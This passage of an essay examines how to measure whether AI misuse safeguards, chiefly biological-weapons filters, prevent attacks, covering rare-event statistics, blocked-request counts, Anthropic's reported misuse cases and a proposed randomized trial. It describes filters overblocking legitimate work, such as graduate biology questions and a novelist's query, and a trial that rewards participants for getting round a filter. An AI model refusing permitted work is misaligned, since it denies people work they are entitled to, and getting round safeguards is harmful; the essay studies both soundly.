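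Stein-Perlman argues that a developer only has to avoid adding to the help available from open-weight models, badly guarded models and stolen ones. OpenAI and Anthropic took this into account in their 2025 policies, which allowed them to relax some safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would do so only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival. Such clauses are unusual because they specify an event, observable at least in principle, that would justify weakening a safeguard. However, the event would show that the safeguard had become less useful, not that the danger was small.

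The hardest problem is that attacks are rare. Suppose that one user in 100 million carries out a serious attack each year without safeguards, and that safeguards prevent 90% of attacks. The earlier formula for comparing two groups implies that a researcher would need about 1.1 billion user-years in each group to detect the difference reliably. The unprotected group would have carried out about eleven attacks by then, and governments would be unlikely to wait that long to act. Nobody knows how many people run downloaded models, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. The comparison is more promising for common harms such as fraud, where researchers might find enough cases.

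### Blocked requests and banned accounts

Developers can count the requests they block and the accounts they ban, but these counts don't measure how many attacks were prevented. Suppose that ten of the 100 million conversations people have with a model in a month are with someone who wants to make a biological weapon. A filter that catches 95% of dangerous conversations and wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in a thousand will block nine or ten dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about one blocked conversation in 10,000 is dangerous. If the developer makes the filter less accurate, so that it blocks twice as many harmless conversations, the total number blocked will nearly double even though the filter stops no more dangerous ones.

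Stopping ten dangerous conversations probably prevents fewer than ten attacks. All ten might be with one person. If they are with ten different people, most would probably have failed anyway. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, about one novice in twenty completed the central tasks with unfiltered AI, and those tasks are only part of making and using a weapon. Some of the ten will also get the same help elsewhere. A banned user can do that too, or open another account.

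Like a bank's log of wrong guesses, the count also leaves out people who were deterred from trying and those who got past the filter unnoticed.

Investigated cases are better evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). It also said it had blocked people from using its models for cyberattacks and surveillance (ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI*, 2026). Anthropic said no company had previously shared public evidence of possible misuse of its models for biological weapons (Zimmermann, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, 2026).

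These cases count against the view that nobody with relevant skills would use a model in this way. But "could support" leaves open whether the scientists wanted a weapon, whether they would have succeeded, and whether Claude was helping them with anything they couldn't have done themselves. Developers could make such announcements more useful by saying how many suspicious cases they investigated, how many showed signs of intent, and what the people did after losing access.

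### Costs to legitimate users

False alarms block people with honest purposes. When Anthropic retrained a filter to resist newly discovered attacks, the share of ordinary graduate-level biology questions it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could lower that rate by training the filter on more examples of harmless biology.

Some results that look like successes may also show that safeguards block legitimate work. The filters Anthropic was preparing to release in 2025 blocked 72.3% of the questions in a public virology test, from which the test's makers had removed some clearly hazardous material. Anthropic reported the figure as evidence that the filters covered a broad range of dangerous topics. But the filters would also usually block a virologist who asked a similar question about a failed experiment.

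Safeguards can hinder even people who do no laboratory work. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's article, Kaj Sotala described asking Claude how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The answer stopped in the middle of a sentence that mentioned "biological monitoring", and he guessed that the genetically engineered characters in his story had set off the filter. This is one anecdote about a trivial loss, but such losses add up when millions of people use a model.

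Anthropic lets some customers with a legitimate need use its models without the filters, after checking the organisation and its security. These exemptions reduce the burden on large laboratories, but probably help students and independent researchers less. Anthropic relies on vetting and monitoring for the exempt customers instead, so by its own judgement the filters are not always necessary to keep the risk acceptable.

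### Rewriting one claim

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Such evidence would also make claims about misuse easier to check.

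Take the claim "our model needs a biological filter to prevent a catastrophe". It doesn't say who would cause the catastrophe or when, and no observation could refute it. A developer could replace it with this one: *among adults with no laboratory training who use this model for eight weeks, 20% will complete a set of laboratory tasks without the filter, and 10% will complete them with it.*

The tasks would be harmless stand-ins, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The developer would train a copy of the filter to treat them as forbidden, since the real filter might let them through. It would then randomly assign 1,200 people to use the model with or without this copy. Both groups would face the model's other safeguards, so the trial would measure what the filter added to them. People in the filtered group should get a bonus for getting round the filter, because a real attacker would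 try to do so.

The developer must also state in advance the smallest difference that would justify keeping the filter. Suppose the filter costs $25 million a year in computing and blocked honest work. Suppose also that, by a calculation like that of Clymer and colleagues, each percentage point it takes off novices' success rate prevents $5 million a year in expected damage. The filter then breaks even at a difference of five points. A developer that especially fears an irreversible loss could set a lower threshold, but it would need a larger trial.

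Equal results with and without the filter wouldn't be enough to justify removing it. If 20% of each group completed the tasks, the filter would be useless against a real danger, and the developer ought to replace the filter with something better. The rule should therefore allow removal only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups lies entirely below five percentage points and fewer than 10% of the unfiltered group complete the tasks.

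With 600 people in each group, the trial could give a clear answer. If 7% of people succeeded with or without the model, close to the rate Hong and colleagues found with only the internet, the result would meet both conditions about 92% of the time. If the developer's claim was right, the result would almost never meet them. If the true difference was exactly five points, the developer would wrongly remove the filter at most about one time in forty.

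The trial would be about eight times as large as the one by Hong and colleagues, and its result would apply only to novices and this kind of attack. Trained biologists would need a separate trial. The developer might have released a stronger model by the time the results arrived, but companies often keep offering smaller and older models for everyday work. If both conditions were met, the developer could switch the filter off for novices on the tested model and any less capable one, and leave it on for stronger models until someone had tested them.
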